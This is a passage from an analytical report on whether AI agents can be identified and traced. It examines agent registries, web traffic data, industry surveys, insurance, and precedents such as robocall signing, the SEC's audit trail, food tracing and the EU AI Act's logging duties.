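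Amazon evidently recognised Muse without the agent's cooperation, since customers who used it saw a warning about "an unauthorized AI agent". Identification makes refusing agents easier and more reliable, but a large company can manage without it. A small shop probably can't, and it would gain more from signatures.

Amazon's treatment of OpenAI's agents suggests that it would have blocked Muse even if Muse had signed every request. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon says such agents must "operate openly" and accept a shop's decision not to take part, and it compares them to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement. This position is coherent, but it means that a company whose agent identifies itself must still negotiate for access, and it may have nothing Amazon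 wants. In a follow-up, *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) leaves open whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents and how money will change hands.

Amazon is an unusual retailer because it has a large advertising business and its own agents. A merchant that struggles to attract customers might welcome any agent with a working payment card. Still, Amazon's example gives agent makers a reason to hesitate before signing requests. Amazon's cloud service signs agents' requests by default, which would help Amazon's store refuse them.

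### A registry that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls. Unlike a payment network that approves each agent, these registries let anyone add one for a small fee. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services, and a reputation registry holds ratings from other parties. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but that registry had not launched on the main networks by May 2026.

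Registration took off after the launch on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry on three blockchains up to 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
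| Share owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents (7%) had a valid file offering a service, and even these may not be in use. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the entries.

Ownership is spread much more evenly on BNB Smart Chain, but that may not mean its registry is healthier. Two template descriptions account for 85% of the agents there that have a usable description. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes registries inflated by a few wallets that each register dozens of agents from those inflated by many throwaway wallets with one agent each. The second pattern fits people trying to collect free tokens, and it would produce this kind of even ownership. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only the first pattern.

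The ratings are no better. To see why, suppose a buyer takes the plain average of an agent's ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero, and the registry accepts numbers far larger than that. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of making or ruining a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

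The standard's designers warned against using the plain average. They expect buyers to count only reviewers they trust and outside services to rate the reviewers, but those services don't exist yet. The ratings also mix scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and agents' revenue in dollars. When Xiong and colleagues removed the reviewers they had flagged, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid rating left.

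Growth has continued anyway. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities across 26 networks on 3 August. The standards around them are new. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards made specifically for AI or agents were final.

The bigger problem for accountability is that an entry lists a wallet, which anyone can create without giving a name. The owner can also transfer the entry to someone else. A person with a complaint could find the agent's number and complete public history and still have nobody to send the complaint to.

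### Are both sides joining?

Manufacturers began registering for barcodes years before most shops had scanners to read them. Such a delay is less of a problem for Web Bot Auth, because a company like Cloudflare can check signatures for all the sites it serves, without any shop needing new equipment, and a few large agent makers can sign a large share of agent traffic. Agent makers have started signing and sites have started checking, but nobody can yet say how far either has got.

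ERC-8004 looks much more like the early barcode, with many registrations but few signs that anyone relies on them. However, the manufacturers who registered early for barcodes already had products in stores, while some ERC-8004 registrants may not have working agents.

A more important difference is that a grocer and a soup maker both wanted the soup to sell, so the grocer had no reason to reject a can over its barcode once the scanner could read it. A shop may prefer to deal with customers directly, however well it can identify their agents. Payment networks have interests closer to the grocer's, since they earn fees when a sale goes through. They have moved quickly to design ways of admitting agents, but they can't make a merchant accept one.

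If a group of merchants rejected unsigned agents and then accepted the same agents once they signed their requests, that would be good evidence that identification helps agents gain access. Cloudflare is well placed to look for this, because it began verifying signatures and blocking AI crawlers by default on the same day. Its records could show how many sites later admitted signed crawlers. But letting a crawler read a page is a much smaller concession than letting an agent buy something.

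## Has the spread of agents waited for traceability?

Many companies have put agents to work without waiting for traceability, though mostly on jobs where a mistake does little harm or a person checks the result. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, holds that wide deployment depends on traceability, and warns in an article, "If you can't trace agents, you can't trust agents." If that view is right, agents should still be rare wherever nobody can trace them.

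### What the traffic figures count

Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear reported in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (July 2026) that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. They work for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of the web, and they describe this as agent traffic crossing a "historic threshold".

Most of that traffic doesn't come from agents. Cloudflare sorts requests for HTML, the file that holds a web page's text and layout, into those from humans, AI bots and other bots (*2025 Year in Review*). Search engine crawlers and programs that check whether a site is working both count as non-human. By this measure, bots made 57.4% of requests in the week to 5 June, according to PPC Land. Their share of all web traffic is lower. Weiss (2026), in *The Great Divergence*, put it at 30.5% for the first quarter of the year, when bots already made more than half of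 HTML requests.

In the same quarter, agents that browse, fill in forms and carry out tasks made 0.16% of requests from verified bots. Hadfield and colleagues, citing Cloudflare, report that agent requests increased by more than 1,700%, to over eighteen times their earlier level. Even if agent requests had multiplied by eighteen from their early 2026 level and no other bot traffic had grown, agents would still account for less than 3% of verified bot traffic.

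HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, estimates even faster growth, with traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rising by 7,851% in a year (Fortune, 2026). But *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which covers the same research, notes that agents remained a tiny percentage of the total.

These counts probably miss many agents. An agent that identifies itself as Chrome and uses its user's home connection can look like a person, and an agent that works only inside a company's own systems doesn't appear in web traffic. The figures are good evidence of fast growth from a small base, but they can't reliably be used to estimate how many agents are in use.

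### How many firms use agents

Surveys differ widely on how many companies have agents in production, meaning in real use and not just on trial. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* put the share at 57% of 1,340 respondents, while Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* put it at about 5% (95 of 1,837). Both companies sell software to people who build agents. LangChain's survey was open to anyone and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so 57% is almost certainly too high for companies in general.

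Official statistics have better samples but don't count agents separately. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Britain's Office for National Statistics put the share at 35% in June 2026 for firms with ten or more employees, and only a tenth of those users called their use extensive. Agents are only one kind of AI, so the share of firms using them must be lower.

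Companies nevertheless expect to use many more agents soon. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected at least moderate use within two years, while 21% said they had a mature system for governing agents. Deloitte sells advice on governance, and plans are often delayed, but most of these companies evidently intend to expand before their controls are ready.

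### What the best-known agents document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Copilot agents. All were general-purpose products that anyone could obtain and that could work with little supervision. Each also had to be prominent, for instance by having at least 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

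| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with the model's visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without a detailed record of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Published, stable user-agent string and network addresses | 7 |
| Chrome-like user-agent string and a home or local connection | 6 |
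| Signed web requests | 1 |
| No documented default of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |

ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests. The counts come from public documents and correspondence, and only four developers replied with substantive comments, so some companies may keep logs they don't describe. This limitation matters most for business products, where Staufer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

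Identification is different because a website can't use an identifier that the developer keeps secret. Most of these products became prominent without publishing a reliable way for websites to recognise them, which is strong evidence that agents can spread without identifying themselves to the parties they deal with. A shop can still trace an agent that uses a customer's account, as Amazon could with Comet.

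### Can companies trace their own agents?

Companies that sell security for agents have paid for most of the surveys on this question. The Cloud Security Alliance ran three of them. One was for Strata Identity (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and another was for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, in a second release), and both companies helped write the questions. The third, for Aembit, is reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Okta, which sells login systems, published its own survey results in *Global CISO Insights 2026*.

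| Sponsor | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | 285 IT and security staff, September–October 2025 | 21% keep a real-time list of their agents; 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments |
| Aembit | 228 IT and security staff, January 2026 | 68% can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's; 43% run agents on shared accounts |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security staff, January 2026 | 82% found agents they hadn't known about in the past year |
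| Okta | More than 300 security executives | Fewer than half are confident they know where their agents are, what they can access or what they may do |
| LangChain | 1,340 people, mostly in technology, November–December 2025 | 62% can inspect an agent's individual steps and tool calls |

The first four sponsors sell remedies for the problems they found, so the real gaps may be smaller than they reported. Even if the true share of companies that can trace their agents were double Strata's figure, 44% still couldn't. Token Security's result is also less worrying than it seems, because a company that searches properly will find more unknown agents than one that doesn't search.

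LangChain's 62% and Strata's 28% can both be right, because LangChain and Strata asked different questions. LangChain asked whether a team can see what its agent did, which an engineer needs to know to fix a fault. Strata asked whether the company can connect the action to whoever or whatever started it. Companies seem to have adopted the kind of traceability that helps their own engineers much faster than the kind that would help an outsider find someone responsible. As with Walmart's first radio tags, the party that pays for the second kind gets little of the benefit.

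Even inside a company, tracing an action to an agent may not settle who is responsible for it. When an agent does something unintended, 28% of the organisations in Aembit's survey hold security or IT responsible, 25% developers or engineers, and 18% the business or product owner. Another 15% of respondents didn't know.

### What holds deployment back?

Engineers and security staff name different barriers to deploying agents. In LangChain's survey, the most common barrier was the quality of agents' work, named by 32%, followed by slow responses at 20%. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, security came second at 24.9%. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, based on responses from more than 500 technical leaders, found that the main challenges were connecting agents to existing systems (46%), data quality (42%) and managing change (39%). Anthropic sells models and has little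 reason to emphasise their faults, but practical problems ranked first in both its results and LangChain's.

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed the 86 systems already in production or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Most of the researchers are at universities, though some have ties to companies that sell tools for monitoring agents, such as IBM. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and dates from 2025, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

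Aembit's respondents seem much more interested in tracing. When asked what would most improve their ability to scale agents safely, 52% chose real-time visibility into agents' actions and 45% chose a clear separation between the identities of agents and people. But the reported answers are all security measures, so the survey can't show whether visibility matters more than having an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, also treats monitoring as a foundation for reliable agents, based on a survey of 919 business leaders.

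The two groups may partly be describing the same problem. An engineer who wants to know why an agent keeps choosing the wrong fare will start with its log, so better records could remove the barrier that engineers call quality. Traceability would then help deployment, even though few engineers name the lack of it as an obstacle. So far, that lack has not stopped many of them from deploying agents. NIST observes that in early deployments, features and immediate value have come ahead of security.

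### Does tracing lead companies to use agents more?

In LangChain's survey, 71.5% of respondents with agents in production had full tracing. Combined with the survey's overall totals, this suggests that about 66% of respondents with detailed tracing had agents in production, compared with about 43% of those without it.

The difference is large, but tracing may not be the cause. A team may add tracing because its agent has gone live and customers are complaining. Large companies are also more likely to have agents in production, and can probably better afford monitoring. The clearest finding is that 28.5% of those with agents in production lacked full tracing. LangChain sells tracing software, so it had no reason to exaggerate that number.

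Individual success stories are also hard to interpret. *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026) reports on a LangChain conference where companies described running agents. According to a summary of the report on daily.dev, a site for programmers, Toyota cut the time to deploy an agent from six months to four days by building a shared platform first. Such a platform can save time in many ways, such as by letting each new agent reuse the same connections and tests, so the time saved can't all be attributed to tracing.

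A better test would resemble Basker's study of supermarket scanners. A company could add tracing to its teams' agents at different times and check whether each team then gave its agent more permissions or fixed faults faster. None of the surveys above includes this comparison.

In Aembit's survey, 43% of organisations said that setting up authentication and credentials for a typical agent took one to ten days of engineering. At that rate, fifty agents would take 50 to 500 days, though a shared system should reduce this. The delay from checking tool calls can be negligible, as it was with the program Aegis.

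Storage is cheap too. Suppose an agent calls its model 20 times per task and a company saves 200 kilobytes of text each time, or 4 megabytes per task. At 1,000 tasks a day, the company would have about 1.5 terabytes after a year, which would cost roughly $30 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte per month. Commercial monitoring services can charge much more, and the company also has to pay people to protect and read the records.

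### Could insurance make tracing pay?

Insurance could give deployers a direct reason to keep records, because an insurer needs to estimate how often an agent causes losses and how large they are. Suppose the booking agency wants cover for wrong tickets like the one in the example, which cost €940 more than the economy fare. If its agent has made *n* bookings without a mistake, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

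(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 logged bookings, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and the expected loss as high as €2.82 per booking. After 100,000, the expected loss would be at most about three cents. An insurer that trusted the longer record could charge far less.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for software. A bad update could make the agent buy the wrong ticket for every customer that day. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so one fault in a model could also lead to claims from many companies at once. An insurer would therefore want to know each company's past losses and which model and version it was running.

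After a loss, the insurer can also use records to check whether the mistake happened as the agency describes and whether another company should pay. But it could limit its risk without detailed logs, by capping payouts or requiring a person to approve expensive purchases.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires certified companies to log their agents' activity. These logs should help insurers investigate claims. The requirement alone doesn't show that insurers reward logging, because they can ignore the certificate or ask their own questions. Stronger evidence would be policies that exclude losses from unlogged agents, or lower premiums for certified companies than for similar uncertified ones.

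### Low stakes and high stakes

Companies have mostly used agents where they can do without much tracing. Of the systems Pan and colleagues studied, 52% mainly served the company's own employees, so the company itself usually bears the consequences of a mistake. Only 8% mainly served other software, so a chain of three firms' agents, as in the ticket example, is unusual. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

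These limits partly replace traceability. An engineer who approves an agent's proposed repair can be held responsible for it, and an agent that can only read data can't delete any. The limits remove some of the benefit of automation, but they let companies deploy an agent before they can trace everything it does.

The stakes depend more on what an agent does than on the industry it works in. Finance and banking was among the most common fields in Pan and colleagues' survey, and 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data, but the agents' work was often limited. In one medical system, for example, an agent follows a fixed sequence of steps to help clinicians prepare requests for an insurer's approval. In Token Security's survey, 53% of companies let agents handle low-risk tasks alone while people review riskier ones, and only 13% let agents work fully autonomously.

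Experts tend to want both a record and a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that laboratories require a person to confirm any consequential or irreversible use of an instrument. It also recommends logging who made the request, which tool the agent used, the settings and result, and any operator override. This is advice on safe operation, and a laboratory might still use agents without following it.

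Adoption figures leave out the agents that companies decided not to deploy, so poor traceability could still be blocking high-stakes uses. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* calls risk management "the real constraint" on adoption, and partly attributes this to the poor state of identity systems for software. Pan and colleagues' interviews provide more concrete evidence than this analyst's judgement. In 5 of the 20 cases, fitting an agent into older systems with existing security and compliance requirements limited what it could do or where the company could use it. Those requirements could include logs and identifiers, but also other rules, such as those about where confidential data may go.

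## What have legal duties to trace and keep records achieved?

Companies that trace their agents mostly do so to help their own engineers. A law could make them keep the records that outsiders need, and the United States has passed such laws for telephone calls, share trading and food. The telephone and share-trading laws have been in force long enough to have results.

### Signed telephone calls

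A caller can make someone else's phone display a false number. Scammers use this to pose as a bank, a tax office or a neighbour, often in automated calls known as robocalls. Under a law of 2019, the TRACED Act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required phone companies to sign calls using a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) describes the process, which works roughly like this:

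1. The caller's phone company attaches a small data file to the call, with the number the caller is showing, the company's own name and a grade.
2. The company signs the file with a private key. The matching certificate comes from one of eleven approved authorities, which issue certificates only to authorised phone companies.
3. The company that delivers the call checks the signature.
4. It uses the grade, along with other clues, to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

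An A means the caller's phone company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. A C means it is passing on a call it knows little about, such as one from abroad.

The signature identifies a phone company, and only that company can identify the caller. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024) compare the signature to a postmark in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), the system can't detect whether a call is a scam or whether an AI will be speaking.

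Large phone companies had to start signing calls by June 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023. Even so, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of phone companies that run its software. That was the highest share TransNexus had recorded.

Small companies account for much of the shortfall. TNS (2026), another supplier to the industry, found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. Many small carriers still use older equipment that can't carry the signature, so calls lose it on the way. U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025), a consumer group, reviewed the filings of 9,242 phone companies and found that only 44% had fully installed the required measures by September 2025, down from 47% a year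 earlier, as CBS News reported.

### Did unwanted calls fall?

Americans received 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, down from 52.8 billion in 2024, according to figures from the call-blocking company YouMail quoted in *52.5B Robocalls in 2025* (Sivesind, 2026). Many of these calls are legal, such as pharmacy reminders, but the total is no evidence that signing has solved the problem.

Prasad and colleagues looked further back, using phone lines that nobody owns, so nearly every call is unsolicited. They estimate that robocalls fell by 25% to 50% over about five years, but say they can't attribute this to any single cause. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which runs the national Do Not Call list, barely changed over the same period. A later study, *Robocalls* (2026), says the decline "was true at the time", and the flat figures since 2024 suggest it has stopped.

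Call signing may have helped a little. The Congressional Research Service says it has been credited with a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but that its effect on the total number of robocalls is hard to pinpoint. The FTC received 2.6 million Do Not Call complaints in the 2025 financial year. Robocall complaints were still well below their 2017 peak, and the agency attributes the drop to law enforcement against internet phone companies and suppliers of dialling software (Orrick (2026)).

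Meanwhile, more of the unwanted calls were being signed. The signed share of calls to Prasad and colleagues' lines rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024. A second, commercial set of lines received 948,775 calls in early 2024, of which 44.3% had an A, 12.8% a B, 24.5% a C, and 18.4% no signature. Some of these callers were legitimate businesses, but a valid signature clearly did not show that a call was welcome.

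The grades do carry some information. TransNexus's figures for August 2026 work out as follows for every 10,000 calls:

| Grade | Calls | Robocalls among them | Share that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 | 1.6% |
| B | 570 | 22 | 3.8% |
| C | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |

A call graded C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A. But A-grade calls are so common that they made up 54 of the 138 robocalls in the table, or 39%. The grade is therefore useful as one clue in a spam filter, but an A alone would be a poor reason to let a call through.

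### How a false signature gets an A

Under the standard, each phone company decides what counts as a customer's right to use a number. In January 2024, Lingo Telecom carried robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. It gave the calls an A rating only because its customer had certified its right to use the numbers. That claim was false, although the calls' signatures were technically valid.

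Resellers, which buy phone service in bulk and sell it on, create a second gap. A reseller may know who the caller is, while the company that signs the call knows only the reseller. The same problem arises when an AI agent works through an intermediary, because whoever signs for the agent may not know who its principal is.

Phone companies also earn money from the calls they carry, which gives them a reason not to check their customers closely. In August 2026, the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A grade to 71% of the calls they signed, according to TransNexus. The FCC now proposes to specify how a company must verify a customer's number and to fine companies $1,000 for each call they grade improperly.

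### Finding the caller

Signing was meant to help investigators as well as spam filters. Each phone company's records show only which company handed it the call, so the Industry Traceback Group, which the FCC oversees, has to trace the call one company at a time. It asks the company that delivered the call which company handed it over, then asks that previous company the same question, and continues until it reaches the first company in the chain or a dead end. The first company must then investigate its customer.

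The three firms in the wrong-ticket case would need something similar. For phone calls, though, a single group makes the requests, and every company must by law answer within 24 hours. The group handles more than 300 requests a month.

Prasad and colleagues studied a set of FTC actions, based on these traces, against companies that bring foreign calls into the United States. They matched the recordings in the case files with calls to their own phone lines and found that about 99% of the targeted campaigns had stopped. The surviving campaigns had spread their calls over as many as ten phone companies.

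This is the best evidence that tracing calls reduces harm, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers define a campaign as a set of calls that play the same recording, so a caller who made a new recording would count as having stopped. The investigations also came an average of 387 days after the first observed call. Many campaigns are short, and about half of the callback numbers the researchers collected were in use for less than a day, so some of the targeted campaigns would have ended anyway. The investigated campaigns accounted for only 5.5% of the robocalls in the study.

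Callers who are found rarely pay their fines. The FCC can impose a fine but has to ask the Department of Justice to collect it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and that the department actively pursued two. None of the penalties imposed in 2023 was collected that year. In 2024 the department won a $9.9 million penalty against a man in Idaho and one of $10 million against a phone company that could not pay.

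The phone companies that let the calls in are easier to find. One analysis cited by the FCC attributed 80% of illegal calls to 25 carriers. But other companies may keep doing business with these carriers even after they are identified. Consumer advocates told the FCC that repeated traces had led to one provider, SK Teleco, and that downstream companies kept accepting its calls.

Expelling a bad company doesn't always work either. After the FCC struck many providers from its database of companies with anti-robocall plans, the body that governs call signing checked whether they should also lose the right to sign calls. It identified 52 candidates and removed only a few (STI-GA, 2026). One complication was that a provider can have a second filing under an affiliate's or owner's name. A registry of AI agents would face the same problem.

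### The stock market's audit trail

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, partly because every exchange and broker kept separate records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded by ordering a single database of all orders and trades in US shares and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail, and approved the plan for it in 2016.

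Suppose a fund sends an order to its broker, which passes it to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange. Each of them reports its own part, including any change or cancellation, and the system joins the reports into one history. An investigator can then trace a suspicious trade back to the customer's account. This linked record, which the buyer of the wrong ticket lacks, exists because a regulator made thousands of competing firms report in a common format.

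The consolidated audit trail has been expensive. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost $55.8 million a year, but the budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, according to a summary by PRIA (2026). Building the system had cost over $500 million by then (Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*).

The SEC has since cut back the consolidated audit trail. In March 2026 it approved changes that it expects to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026), including one that lets the operators delete data older than three years (RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026)). The changes brought the 2026 budget down to about $147 million, still more than two and a half times the original estimate.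 More than $75 million of that goes on cloud hosting, according to Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026).

Brokers and exchanges pay for the CAT, but regulators get most of the use. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' trade association SIFMA, argues that the SEC has no incentive to control costs it doesn't bear. SIFMA is an interested party, and its claim that brokers fund the vast majority of the CAT is hard to reconcile with the 2026 budget, which projects two dollars in fees from brokers for every one from exchanges. But its point about incentives is sound, and Walmart's first radio tags had the same problem. A federal court struck down the funding plan in July 2025 but suspended its ruling so that the SEC could do an economic analysis (Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel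 Court Win* (2025)).

The trail has helped catch wrongdoers. In December 2022 the SEC accused a trader at a large asset manager of tipping off an associate about the firm's upcoming orders, a scheme it valued at $47 million. The SEC said its staff uncovered the scheme by analyzing the trail. Both men pleaded guilty in the criminal case. Nobody had complained, so the scheme might have gone unnoticed without a record that covered several firms.

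It is much less clear how often this happens, because there seems to be no public count of the cases that depended on the trail. Without one, the cost per case can't be calculated. In February, a decade after the SEC approved the audit trail, its chairman, Atkins (2026), told the Senate that he had ordered a full review, in which his staff will examine the trail's "regulatory use", among other things.

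Privacy objections led the SEC to reduce the personal data it collected. The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the same database as their trades. Critics objected that the government would be watching millions of investors who weren't suspected of wrongdoing, and that the database would be an obvious target for hackers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers.

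Each customer now appears in the trail under a code that stays the same across brokers, and an investigator who wants the name has to ask a broker for it. The registry of agents that Hadfield and colleagues propose would work similarly. The trail suggests that this arrangement is workable where the law requires every broker to know its customers. A login service that holds only an email address could not fill the broker's role.

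### Tracing food

Food tracing laws are meant to help officials find contaminated lettuce before more people eat it. Since the early 2000s, most American food companies have had to record the immediate supplier and recipient of each food they handle.

Those records were poor evidence. In 2009 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services bought 40 products, tried to trace them through every stage of supply, and succeeded with five. For most of the others it could identify only the companies that had probably handled the product. More than half of the companies it contacted had not kept all the contact details the law required. Many records also didn't show which incoming batch had gone into which outgoing one, so batches couldn't be linked even where both companies had kept their records.

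A newer rule from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses that for foods with a history of safety problems, such as leafy greens, soft cheese, shell eggs and nut butter. The firm that first packs the food, or turns it into something else, gives the batch a lot code. Every later firm must record that code when it receives or ships the food, along with the date, the quantity and the other party's location. Firms must keep the records for two years and normally hand them to the FDA within 24 hours of a request. In an outbreak, the agency can ask for the records in a sortable spreadsheet.

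The FDA expected the rule to cost industry more than half a billion dollars a year. Firms were due to comply in January 2026, but many said they couldn't get the codes from their suppliers in time. Congress has told the FDA not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028, so nobody can yet measure whether it speeds up recalls.

Supporters usually quote a figure from a voluntary trial, in which Walmart took almost seven days to trace a packet of sliced mangoes to the farm using ordinary records, and 2.2 seconds using a shared database. The 2.2 seconds is a fair measure of how long it takes to search records once every supplier has entered them. A real outbreak investigation takes longer because officials must first discover that people are ill and work out what they all ate. But saving six days would matter a great deal if contaminated food were still on the shelves.

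### Why some records became evidence

The audit trail led to a conviction because SEC staff searched it for odd patterns, could bring charges, and could link an account to a named person. The State Department's discovery of the Microsoft intrusion also began when staff searched a log.

Call signing lacks some of this. Computers read every signature and can block or label the call. But the signature leads to a phone company, which may know only a reseller, and the caller may be overseas. When a trace does reach someone, the fine often goes uncollected. Phone companies have filed thousands of anti-robocall plans with the FCC, but the worst of them still signed scam calls with an A-level attestation.

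People did read the old food records, and an agency could order firms to act, but the records were too poorly linked to identify a particular firm because no number stayed with the food. Phone calls also lack such a number, so tracing one means asking each company in turn, which takes time and fails whenever a company can't or won't answer.

A duty to log the actions of AI agents should therefore come with a plan for who will check the logs and what would prompt them to look. It should also be clear whether those people can stop the agent or order a refund, and whether the records lead to a firm they can reach. Otherwise, the duty will probably produce many records but have little effect.

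### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duties that can apply to agents. It places them on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer:

| Provision | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
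| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months |

The logs must be kept for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it, though other laws, especially on personal data, can change this period. Banks and other financial firms keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

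These duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a classification that depends on how a system is used, not on whether it is an agent. The Act lists uses such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, marking exams and running critical infrastructure, and also covers AI used as a safety component in products like lifts and medical devices. An agent that rejects job applications is normally covered, but the agent that bought the wrong ticket isn't.

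These duties do not apply yet. They were to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. The duties therefore have no results to assess yet, and the older American mandates remain the best guide.

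Under Article 12, the logged events must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer to monitor it. The Act gives a minimum list of what to log only for systems that recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

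Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, describes what a logging function should be able to do and gives a common model for the information about each event. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but once the EU formally recognises one, regulators presume that companies following it comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Recognised standards could matter more in practice than the wording of Article 12, because software makers will build what the standards describe.

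### A rejected application

Suppose an employer's agent passes a job application to a recruitment firm's agent, which calls a testing company's agent to score the candidate. The candidate is rejected and suspects the score was wrong.

If all three agents are high-risk systems, each firm should have a log, and a regulator can demand to see it. The candidate can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, but has no right under Article 12 to read the logs. If the complaint comes in the seventh month, all three firms may already have lawfully deleted their logs.

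An investigator may also be unable to connect the three firms' logs. The Act doesn't require the firms to share a task number, record who passed what authority to whom, or give each running copy of an agent an identifier. Providers must register most listed high-risk systems in an EU database, which lets an investigator find a product and the company behind it, but not the configured agent or the running copy. The employer's log might show only that it sent the application to "the recruiter's system", and the investigator would then have to ask the recruiter which agent handled it.

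Otsuka and colleagues observe that the Act classifies risk without assigning responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. It therefore also leaves open who would be responsible if the testing company's agent did something the employer never authorised. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required certain disclosures so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. The candidate would learn from these that an AI was involved, but not whose it was.

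### Singapore and the United States

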